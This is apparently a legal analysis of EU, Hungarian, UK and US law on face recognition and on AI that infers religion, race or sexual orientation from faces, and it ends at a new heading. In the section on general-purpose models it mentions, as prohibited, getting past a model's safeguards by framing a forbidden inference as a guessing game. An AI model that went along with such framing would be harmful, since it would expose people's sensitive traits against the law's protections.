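The ban depends on what a system is for, regardless of its accuracy, so a vendor can't avoid it by showing that its classifier is no better than guessing. The European Commission's examples include systems claimed to deduce race from a voice, or religion from faces or tattoos. Another example is a system that guesses social media users' political orientation from the faces in their photographs and sends them political messages.

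The list includes race but, unlike Article 9 GDPR, does not mention ethnic origin. A company selling a detector of Uyghur faces might argue that Uyghurs are an ethnic group, not a race. That argument seems weak, because the software classifies people by inherited facial features, which is close to what most people mean by race. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses "ethnicity" where the Act uses "race", though that may only be a translator's choice.

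### Try-on filters, dataset labels, head counts and eye colour

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes categorisation that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The European Commission mentions filters that categorise a shopper's face so that she can preview a product on herself. An online optician could therefore measure customers' face shapes to show how frames would look on them. The exception would not cover also using those measurements to guess which customers are Jewish and show them Hanukkah offers, because the shop can sell glasses without guessing customers' religion or ethnicity.

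Companies may also label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully. For example, a developer might pay volunteers for portraits and label them by ethnicity to make sure that a recruitment tool doesn't disadvantage any group. The Commission gives a similar example. The exemption doesn't cover a data broker that downloads portraits in breach of the GDPR, adds each person's probable religion and sells the file.

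A harder case is a photo agency that holds its pictures lawfully and labels them by race so that customters can search by race. The Act exempts "any labelling or filtering" of such datasets, whatever the purpose. The European Commission explains the exemption mainly by the need to prevent discrimination, but its examples also include medical diagnosis and police work on images of child abuse. The agency can reasonably argue that the exemption covers it, but the argument would be much weaker if the agency began using the labels to make decisions about the people pictured.

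The ban doesn't apply if a system categorises a whole group without looking at the individuals in it. Suppose a museum measures the ethnic make-up of its visitors with a camera system that classifies each face and keeps only the daily totals. The Future of Privacy Forum places such "attribute estimation" outside the ban, but the European Commission lists it as an example of individual categorisation, even when its purpose is to count people by ethnicity. The Commission is right about the technology. The software has to classify each face before it can calculate the totals, so the museum should assume that the ban applies.

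Sorting people by eye or skin colour does not count as inferring race, according to the Commission. A make-up brand can therefore group portraits by skin tone to recommend a foundation. But an advertiser might use dark skin as a proxy for race to hide advertisements for flats from some people. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the problem of systems that infer nothing explicitly but produce a similar outcome, and the Commission's guidelines don't resolve it. An investigator would have to look for the system's real purpose in sales material, instructions and category names.

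### Health, gender identity and headscarves

Health, disability and gender identity are not on the list, so the ban doesn't cover software that claims to recognise Parkinson's disease from the way someone walks or to identify transgender people. Leaving out gender identity is hard to defend, because exposure can endanger transgender people as much as it endangers gay people.

The European Commission also says the ban does not cover sorting people by clothes or accessories "such as scarfs or crosses", or by their social media activity. A company could therefore train software to find headscarves in profile pictures and sell the results as a list of Muslim women without breaching Article 5(1)(g), unless the software guessed religion from bodily features. This is odd, since a headscarf is probably a better guide to religion than a face. The rule also treats a cross tattooed on a wrist, which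 counts as a bodily feature, differently from a cross on a chain.

The table compares the ban with Article 9 GDPR.

| What the system does | Article 5(1)(g) AI Act | Article 9 GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses religion from facial features | Banned | Special category data |
| Guesses religion from headscarves | Not banned | Special category data |
| Guesses Parkinson's disease from gait | Not banned | Special category data |
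| Guesses gender identity from facial features | Not banned | Not listed by name, but possibly health data |
| Sorts people by eye colour | Not banned | Probably ordinary data |

A vendor may find it hard to prove that its headscarf detector uses only clothing. If the training pictures also showed faces, the software may have learned from those too. A useful test is to cover the faces and run the software on the pictures again. If many labels change, the software is using faces and the ban probably applies.

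### A general model that can make forbidden guesses

A vision-language model may be able to guess someone's religion from a portrait even though nobody designed it to. The European Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems too, but divides the responsibility between providers and the companies that use their systems. A company that tells the model to sort portraits by sexual orientation is using it for a forbidden purpose. The Commission also expects companies not to bypass a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the task as a guessing game.

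The model's developer shouldn't offer a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a forbidden way, and should build in safeguards where feasible and proportionate. But where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, as Article 5(1)(g) does, the Commission accepts that the developer may not be able to do much more than forbid the use in its terms, give customers proper instructions and act on misuse it learns about. The developer doesn't have to monitor everything its customers do. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 5.

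It is less clear whether a developer breaks the ban merely by selling a model that answers such questions. The definition of biometric categorisation depends on the system's purpose, and sorting people is not the purpose of a general model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a more explicit ban on systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Even a provider that doesn't intend such images breaks this ban if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The lawmakers did not extend this test to Article 5(1)(g), so a developer's duty to prevent sensitive inferences rests largely on non-binding guidelines.

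### Copying faces from the internet

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which means copying facial images in bulk from the internet or from security camera footage. One of the European Commission's examples closely matches Clearview's business, though it doesn't name the company. Scraping is still untargeted if it follows websites' opt-out signals.

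The ban doesn't cover searching for pictures of one wanted criminal or a defined group of victims, because such a search is targeted. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody's pictures. However, the ban covers only scraping that involves AI, so a company might argue that it used an ordinary download program. The ban also doesn't apply to a database that was completed before February 2025 and hasn't been expanded with AI-based scraping since, though the GDPR still applies. Searching a finished database falls under other rules, including those on police identification.

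The guidelines seem to conflict on databases that nobody uses to recognise people. In paragraph 226, the Commission considers it enough that a database can be used for face recognition, even if it has other purposes. In paragraph 234, it excludes databases used only to train or test models without identifying anyone. A company that keeps searchable face templates has a weaker claim to that exclusion, since it could start matching faces at any time.

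### Rules for systems that escape the ban

Systems that use biometric data to infer other traits protected by Article 9 GDPR, such as health, are high-risk under the AI Act. Companies may sell and use them but must meet requirements, including on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A detector that relies only on headscarves isn't covered by these rules either, because clothing isn't biometric data.

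The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements apply to high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

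A system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, even if the software makes serious errors.

Under Article 50(3), companies that use biometric categorisation must also tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, except in some police uses. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. For example, a shop must tell customers if its advertising screen guesses their age and sex from their faces.

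### Sensitive data for bias testing

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to obtain the ethnicity labels needed for bias tests. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council describe such testing as a substantial public interest, which links it to the GDPR exception of that name.

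To use sensitive data to correct bias, the company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must also pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who can see them, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary, and the final text includes that requirement.

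Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the data. A public collection like FairFace, which anyone can download, could hardly meet this condition. Each company may therefore have to recruit its own volunteers, which will be hardest for small ones.

### Why consent does not lift the ban

A dating app that predicts from users' selfies whether they are gay would be illegal even if users explicitly consented. Valid consent would satisfy Article 9 GDPR, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The new ban on intimate images does not apply if the person shown explicitly consents, which suggests that lawmakers write such an exception into the text when they want one.

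The Future of Privacy Forum sees an unresolved conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR, which the Forum thinks takes priority, so it is unclear what happens when the GDPR allows something that the AI Act forbids. The European Commission says the ban narrows the processing that data protection law would otherwise permit. The Commission's view seems better, because consent lifts the GDPR's own prohibition but doesn't give a company a right to run the classifier. The company can therefore obey both laws by not running it.

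### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches a ban in Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts.

Enforcement has started slowly. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but a year later the European Parliament and Council were still citing delays in setting them up. The Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision highly fragmented. Its analysis of Article 5(1)(g) takes its examples from the guidelines and cites no fine or court ruling under the ban. The decisions against Clearview described earlier all applied data protection law.

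Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If an advertising firm misuses someone else's model, the national authority remains responsible. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority, even if the system has not affected them.

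### The advertising firm and the hair-dye variant

The invented firm's main business meets all five conditions of Article 5(1)(g). The firm runs an AI system in the EU that uses face templates to label each account by religion and sexual orientation. The exception for ancillary features doesn't apply, because the firm could technically show advertisements without these guesses. The labelling exemption doesn't apply either, because the firm collected the pictures unlawfully and uses the labels to target the people in them. Switching to a vision-language model wouldn't change this if the model still based its labels on faces. Advertisers who only buy access to the audience probably aren't deployers, since they don't control the system.

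In the hair-dye variant, the firm still categorises individuals from biometric data, but hair colour is not among the characteristics listed in Article 5(1)(g), so that ban doesn't apply. The firm may have to tell people about the system under Article 50(3), though it is unclear whether someone is "exposed" to software that analyses an old profile picture.

The firm could still break the scraping ban in both versions by the way it collects pictures. It copies faces in bulk, and if it keeps the templates, it has a database that face recognition software could search. It might argue that its download program is not AI and that it never recognises anyone. The second argument fails once the firm adds names by face matching, because it then builds its gallery of named photographs to recognise people. Deleting the templates and pictures would reduce the risk in the hair-dye variant.

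The maximum fine for a small firm is much higher under the GDPR than under the AI Act. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000 for breaching Article 5 of the AI Act, but up to €20 million under the GDPR.

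## Judging police face recognition at protests, Pride marches and places of worship

The AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits doesn't cover police face recognition that only identifies people. But if police match a face at a Pride march or the door of a mosque to an identity card, anyone who reads the record of the match can guess that person's sexual orientation or religion without a trait classifier.

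### What attendance reveals

The strength of the guess depends on who else attends. Suppose 5% of a city's adults are gay and they are ten times as likely as other people to join a march. By the odds formula used for the kitchen photograph, a marcher picked at random has a 34% chance of being gay. If the march attracts many supporters who aren't gay, the chance is lower, and attendance reveals more about politics. Friday prayers at a small mosque attract few people who aren't Muslim, so even one visit is stronger evidence.

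A wrong match creates a false record of attendance. A man who spent the day at home may then have to explain to the police, and perhaps to his family, why he was recorded as being at Pride.

A police face recognition record from a protest, Pride march or place of worship is usually special category data, because face matching identifies people uniquely and linking a name to such an event or place can reveal the person's sexual orientation or beliefs, as the partner's name could in *OT*.

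### Hungary's ban on Pride

A 2021 Hungarian law banned giving children access to material that "promotes" homosexuality or gender change. On 18 March 2025 parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, extended this ban to public assemblies. It passed the amendments within a day, and they took effect on 15 April. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) notes that Hungary was the first EU country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies.

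Anyone who joined a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, and its organiser risked a year in prison. The state could collect the fines the way it collects taxes after 30 days, even during an appeal. Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) adds that covering one's face at any assembly is punishable by up to a year in prison, so marchers could not lawfully hide from the cameras.

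Hungarian police have been able to use face recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences that carry a prison sentence. The 2025 amendments extended this power to all petty offences, including jaywalking. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition* describes how the search works. The police send a still picture, which can come from their own footage of a march, to a national system that computes a face template and compares it with templates from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns codes for the five closest entries, and the police decide which of them may be the suspect. Two experts must independently confirm a match in the standard procedure, but not in the automatic procedure for petty offences.

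If the five entries belong to different people, at least four are not the person in the picture. Searching for 10,000 marchers could therefore produce 50,000 candidates, at most 10,000 of them correct. A foreign visitor may not be in the register, in which case all five candidates would be wrong.

The government said it wanted to protect children, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*. In April 2025 parliament also amended the constitution so that children's right to moral, physical and spiritual development outranks every other right except the right to life. Michigan Public's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025) notes that the outranked rights include the right to assemble peacefully. Child protection is a legitimate aim, but it hardly explains why the police needed to identify adults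 after a peaceful march. A fine can't undo what a child has already seen, so it can only discourage people from attending the next march.

Critics also objected that the law was too vague. It doesn't define "depicts", "propagates" or "substantial element", the words that decide whether an assembly is illegal. In May 2025 the police accepted a small rainbow march. Less than two weeks later, they banned a bigger event with the same agenda. According to the three Hungarian organisations, Supreme Court rulings allow the police to ban an assembly because one of its speakers is known to be LGBTQI. The European Parliament's *Hungary's Pride ban* (2025) reports that the court also refused to check the law against the European Convention on Human Rights.

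### What the police did at the marches

The police banned Budapest Pride in 2025, but it went ahead in June as a municipal event supported by the mayor, Gergely Karácsony. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, reports that the organisers estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000, the largest in the event's history. The authorities said they would not open petty offence proceedings against participants.

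That announcement matters because Hungarian police may request face matching only within a formal proceeding. Without one, they had no obvious legal way to identify ordinary marchers. They did open a criminal investigation into the mayor, but they did not need face recognition to identify him.

The police also banned the march in Pécs, the only annual LGBTQI-themed assembly outside the capital. Its organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, held it anyway. In his case too, the police already knew who he was. They questioned him as a suspect, and prosecutors later charged him.

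The three organisations describe no case of police identifying a marcher by face recognition. The law allowed the police to use it, but there is no good evidence that they used it on the crowd. Official secrecy makes this lack of evidence less reassuring. Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities for the software's make, accuracy, speed and capacity, but they refused. Police bodies said they collected no statistics on wrong identifications. The police also film almost all assemblies and may keep the footage for as long as a proceeding lasts.

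### Where Hungarian law stands now

Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. On 21 April the CJEU ruled that the 2021 restrictions on content about homosexuality and gender identity violated EU law, and prosecutors then dropped the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel.

The police allowed Budapest Pride in June 2026, although the ban they had relied on a year earlier was still in force. They could have cited the CJEU's ruling but published no reasons. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene that this suggested they had followed the government's wishes in both years. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). If he is right, marchers' safety depended largely on who was in office.

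Hungary's parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law on 13 October 2026 (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*, 2026). The assembly ban works by referring to that law, so it should now prohibit little. In November the KDNP, Fidesz's ally, asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the amended law (Bábel, *A KDNP 15 pontban kéri a gyermekvédelmi törvény egyes részeinek megsemmisítését*, 2026).

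The extension of face recognition to all petty offences doesn't depend on the child protection law. Meduza doesn't mention any repeal of that extension, the assembly clause or the constitutional amendment, and it reports that rights advocates want other discriminatory provisions reviewed. Pride marches appear safe for now, but police can probably still use face recognition on a demonstrator who commits any petty offence.

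### When police matching is strictly necessary

When police process personal data for work on crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Under Article 10 of the directive, police may process special category data only where this is "strictly necessary" and appropriate safeguards protect the people concerned. The processing must also either be authorised by EU or national law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person concerned has manifestly made public.

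The CJEU explained strict necessity in *V.S.* (C-205/21, January 2023). Bulgarian law required police to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA samples from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution. The court held that police can't collect such data systematically without checking whether they need it in the particular case and whether a less intrusive method would be enough. The seriousness of the alleged offence is part of that check.

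Face matching for jaywalking would clearly fail this test. Identifying peaceful marchers would very probably fail too, because the offence is minor and an officer who needs a name can ask for an identity card. A search for someone who stabbed a marcher would be much more likely to pass, especially if witnesses can't identify the attacker and the police search only for that face.

Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special category data. It would apply if police software scored people as likely troublemakers because they attended a particular mosque. It is less useful against simple face matching, because profiling means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, and finding out someone's name may not count as evaluation. In Hungary, the discrimination came mainly from parliament's choice of which marches to ban. General equality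 rights are a better basis for challenging that choice.

### Live cameras and recorded footage under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a search more strictly if it happens while people are still in front of the camera. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The term means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay.

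Police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety; or to locate or identify a suspect in a listed serious crime. Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

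| | Live identification | Search of recorded images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General position | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Suspected crime | On a list, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offence |
| Approval | Court or independent authority beforehand; in emergencies, police must ask within 24 hours | Court or administrative authority; police must ask within 48 hours at the latest |
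| Approval not needed | No exception | First identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |
| Rules apply from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The rules for recorded images also forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules, so the Law Enforcement Directive is for now the more important limit on such searches in the EU.

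The Hungarian procedure is hard to classify as live or retrospective identification. It analyses still pictures one at a time, as a search of recorded images would, but EDRi argues that the police can open a petty offence case on the spot and submit a new picture through a direct connection. The European Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. A march lasts for hours, so police who filmed someone at noon and received five candidates ten minutes later would be identifying a person who was still there. The same search the next morning would fall under looser rules, even though it would expose the marcher just as much.

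EDRi also argues that the Hungarian law itself violates the ban because it doesn't rule out live searches. That argument is less convincing, because Article 5(1)(h) forbids the use of live systems and nobody has shown that the police used one at Pride. A Commission spokesperson similarly said that legality would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

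Another difficulty is that the ban may not cover joining a banned march, which was only a petty offence, because it concerns law enforcement, which the AI Act defines in terms of criminal offences. EDRi cites a Hungarian data protection law that counts petty offence proceedings as law enforcement, but that law lists petty offences separately from crimes, so it could support either side. EDRi's better argument is that the police could use the same search to find organisers, who did commit a crime under Hungarian law. It adds that excluding petty offences would give the weakest protection to people accused of the least serious acts.

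### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

The European Convention on Human Rights applies whether a search is live or not. Under Article 8, the police may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to face recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* (July 2023).

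In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who faced up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280 at the time, for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

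Glukhin said the police had used face recognition both to identify him from the pictures and to find him in the metro. The Russian government neither clearly admitted nor denied it. The judges accepted his account because the police had found him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. They also noted that Russian law didn't require police to record their use of the technology, so it would have been very hard for him to prove they had used it.

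The court strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but it based its decision mainly on whether using face recognition was necessary. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, his offence was minor, and the data revealed his political opinions. The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. They said live face recognition requires the strongest justification, but didn't rule out using the technology to fight serious crime.

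The ruling would make it very hard for Hungary to defend identifying people merely for joining a march. Hungary's law on face recognition is more explicit than Russia's was, but a peaceful marcher who faces a fine is in much the same position as Glukhin.

### A shopper and protester in Cardiff

In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged two uses of live face recognition in Cardiff. He believed the cameras had scanned him on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The software compared passing faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and almost immediately deleted the template of anyone who didn't match.

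The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found their use of face recognition unlawful on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the use complied with Article 8. The police had failed in their duty to promote equality because they had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities, and the court didn't accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse.

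Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges considered the effect on him very small and held that it didn't become more serious when the cameras scanned many other people too. That seems reasonable for a shopping street but is less convincing for a protest, where cameras can make a whole group of people less willing to attend.

The judgment did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under new policies. With the design the judges examined, the police get no list of who attended if the software really deletes every face that doesn't match a short watchlist. A later search of footage against a national identity register could produce such a list. Searching recorded footage can therefore be more dangerous for worshippers and marchers than live recognition, which the AI Act regulates more strictly.

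### The policing case and the effect on crowds

Police argue that officers can't memorise hundreds of wanted faces and that software finds people they would otherwise miss. London's Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. These results come from searching for people already on police watchlists, so they offer little support for identifying everyone in a crowd.

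Face recognition can also protect the groups it could expose. Mosques, synagogues and Pride marches are targets for attacks, and the AI Act's exception for terrorist threats could cover a live search for a known suspect near one of them. After rioters attacked a mosque in Southport in July 2024, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called for wider use of face recognition. Police can search footage for the people who threw bricks at the mosque without identifying anyone who prays there.

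Opponents reply that cameras keep people away from lawful events. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. But people don't always do what they say they will in surveys. Budapest held the biggest Pride march in its history after marchers were threatened with identification.

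The threat may have deterred some people from the Budapest march despite the size of the crowd. Many probably came because the government had banned the march, and they may have felt safe in such numbers. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how police would deal with thousands of identified demonstrators, the police replied only that they might merge related cases. Someone whose family doesn't know that he is gay has more to lose than €500, and a crowd count can't show whether he stayed at home. The three organisations report that some organisers cancelled events or had to find a sympathetic local authority to host them. These reports are better evidence of deterrence than the general claim that people are afraid, though the vague ban and the threat of prison would have deterred organisers even without cameras.

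### France and the United Kingdom

France's justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, has announced that the authorities will use face recognition to identify participants in the current protest movement, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2 November 2026). The announcement does not show that police have used it, and the risk depends on whether they search for people suspected of violence or for anyone who took part.

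French police can use face recognition to search a national file of criminal suspects. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted these searches as necessary, partly because officers could not compare millions of pictures by hand. By that reasoning, face recognition becomes easier to justify as the police add more people to the file.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, wants a complete ban on face recognition instead of better rules. It traces the technology back to the body measurements that Alphonse Bertillon introduced at the Paris police in 1883, and to the booklets of measurements that France forced on "nomads" from 1912. It mainly argues that face recognition amounts to a permanent identity check that people may not notice. This is a good argument against searching whole crowds, but a weaker one against searching for one violent suspect.

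The United Kingdom has kept the Law Enforcement Directive's rules in national law, but it had no dedicated statute on police face recognition when the government began consulting on one in December 2025. British forces relied on general police powers, data protection law and their own policies. An assessment of a British force needs to account for any changes that followed the consultation.

That same month, the Home Office published test results for the software police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4% for Asian people, but only 0.04% for white people. The equality duty that South Wales Police breached is meant to make forces check for such differences before they use the software.

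### Questions for a police force

An assessor should put these questions in order, because a force without a legal basis has no use for good answers to the rest.

1. Which law allows this particular use, and for which offences? After *Bridges*, a general power to prevent crime is not enough unless clear published rules limit officers' discretion. The force should say whether it searches live or recorded images and who approves each search. It should also produce a log of past searches, since legal authority doesn't show what officers actually did.

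2. Who is on the watchlist, and why? Attending an earlier demonstration is not a good reason. The force should explain where it got the photographs, how it removes people it no longer seeks and what minimum similarity score it uses. If it searches a whole identity register instead, it should explain why a shorter list would not do. A list from the invented advertising firm would be unacceptable, because the firm had no right to make the predictions.

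3. Why does the camera have to be at this place and time? A force looking for a wanted robber can often use a railway station instead of the street outside a mosque. If it expects an attack on the mosque, it should have specific information about the threat and switch the system off when the threat has passed.

4. What does the force keep, and for how long? It should delete the templates of people who match nobody at once, and let an independent inspector check that it does. Ordinary video needs a deadline too, because police can search it later with better software. In *NG* (C-118/22, January 2024), the CJEU ruled that police can't keep even a convicted person's biometric data until death without regularly reviewing whether they still need it.

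5. How does the force avoid revealing belief or orientation? It should forbid searches meant to list who attended an event, restrict access to match records and not tell relatives or employers where it found someone. Leaving "Pride" out of a record helps little if the time and street are still there. The assessor can test this by giving a few sample records, without names, to someone outside the force and asking what they reveal about each person. If the answer includes religion or sexual orientation, the force should remove the details that gave it away, or explain why the investigation can't do without them.

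## Applying the law of the United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a company may usually predict a stranger's religion or sexual orientation from a photograph unless a narrower law forbids it. Federal privacy statutes cover particular fields, such as medical records and credit reports, and state laws cover some of what they leave out. China has a general data protection law that resembles the GDPR in its rules for companies but leaves state bodies much more freedom.

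### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is the strictest of the state laws on face templates. Before a private company obtains a "scan of hand or face geometry", it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must receive a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even if the person agrees.

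Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual losses if these are higher. The Supreme Court of Illinois held in *Rosenbach v Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing any further harm. In 2023 it ruled that every scan of the same person was a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects their biometric data by the same method.

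The act excludes photographs and information derived from them. Companies have argued that this exempts face templates computed from photographs, but federal judges rejected the argument in early cases against Facebook and Google. Enzuzo, a seller of privacy software, considers the tension in the text unresolved. The judges were probably right, because face recognition nearly always starts from an image, and an act that exempted every template made from one would cover very little. Facebook settled its case for $650 million, according to ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*.

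In *Zellmer v Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act did not cover the numbers Facebook had computed from the faces of people without accounts, because those numbers could not identify anyone. A company that only classifies faces by trait can cite this ruling, but its defence is stronger if its software goes straight from pixels to a label without producing a reusable template. Ordinary face templates can match two pictures of the same person, even if the company never uses them that way. Software that produces no template could still fall under the EU AI Act's ban on inferring certain sensitive traits from biometric data.

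### Texas and the $1.4 billion settlement

Texas also forbids companies from capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose without telling people and getting their consent. Consent does not have to be in writing, and only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

The Texas attorney general sued Meta in 2022 over Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, it analysed faces in uploaded pictures to identify the people in them. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. The attorney general called it the largest settlement ever obtained by a single state, and said the case was the first under the state's biometric law. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on one official's priorities.

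Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company can't treat the mere presence of a picture online as consent unless the person shown made it public. Companies could therefore argue that people who post their own portraits have consented, an argument that would probably fail in Europe under the CJEU's reading of "manifestly made public". The Texas law also exempts developing and offering AI systems from the biometric rules unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A classifier that infers religion without identifying anyone may therefore fall outside the Texas rules, although the EU AI Act bans it.

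### Inferred traits in Colorado and California

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) reports that three states have separate biometric laws (Illinois, Texas and Washington) and that several others give biometric data special protection in broader laws. Some of these broader laws protect traits as well as templates, and the protection of traits matters more for the advertising firm.

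The Colorado Privacy Act requires consent for processing sensitive data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. The state's rules extend this to "sensitive data inferences", conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate such a trait. In one of their examples, a company uses location data, which need not be sensitive alone, to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore religious. This approach is closer to the UK's test of intention than to the CJEU's test of what data are capable of revealing.

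A company may draw a sensitive inference about an adult without consent only if the purpose is obvious from the context, the company deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, and it does not share them or use them for any other purpose. An advertising business that sells its inferences can't meet these conditions.

The act has a wider exemption for public information. It does not protect anything that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, which could include an open profile picture. But a prediction is new information, as it would be under the GDPR, and the statute's definition of public information leaves it unclear whether a prediction based entirely on exempt pictures is exempt too. A company that relied on the argument that it only analyses exempt material would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

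A California consumer who asks a business for their data is entitled to the inferences it has drawn about them. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general applied this even to inferences drawn from public sources. According to JD Supra, the business should also explain in detail how it made the inferences. California also expressly excludes biometric information collected without a person's knowledge from what counts as publicly available.

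### Unfair practices and the Rite Aid order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

The FTC applied this test to face recognition in December 2023, in a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, it filled its database with poor-quality pictures, some from employees' phones, and never properly tested the software's accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.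 False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. Deleting the algorithms is important for trait classifiers, because a company that deletes only its photographs can keep using the classifier it built from them.

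The Rite Aid case concerned identification, but the FTC has also treated selling inferred traits as unfair. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's religious views, political activities and health, based on their phones' movements. The same reasoning applies easily to inferences from faces, because people can't avoid a prediction they don't know about and gain little from it.

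This protection is less reliable than a statute. The FTC chooses its cases, its priorities change with the government, and it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. The people affected can't sue under the FTC Act.

### The code in Meta's glasses app
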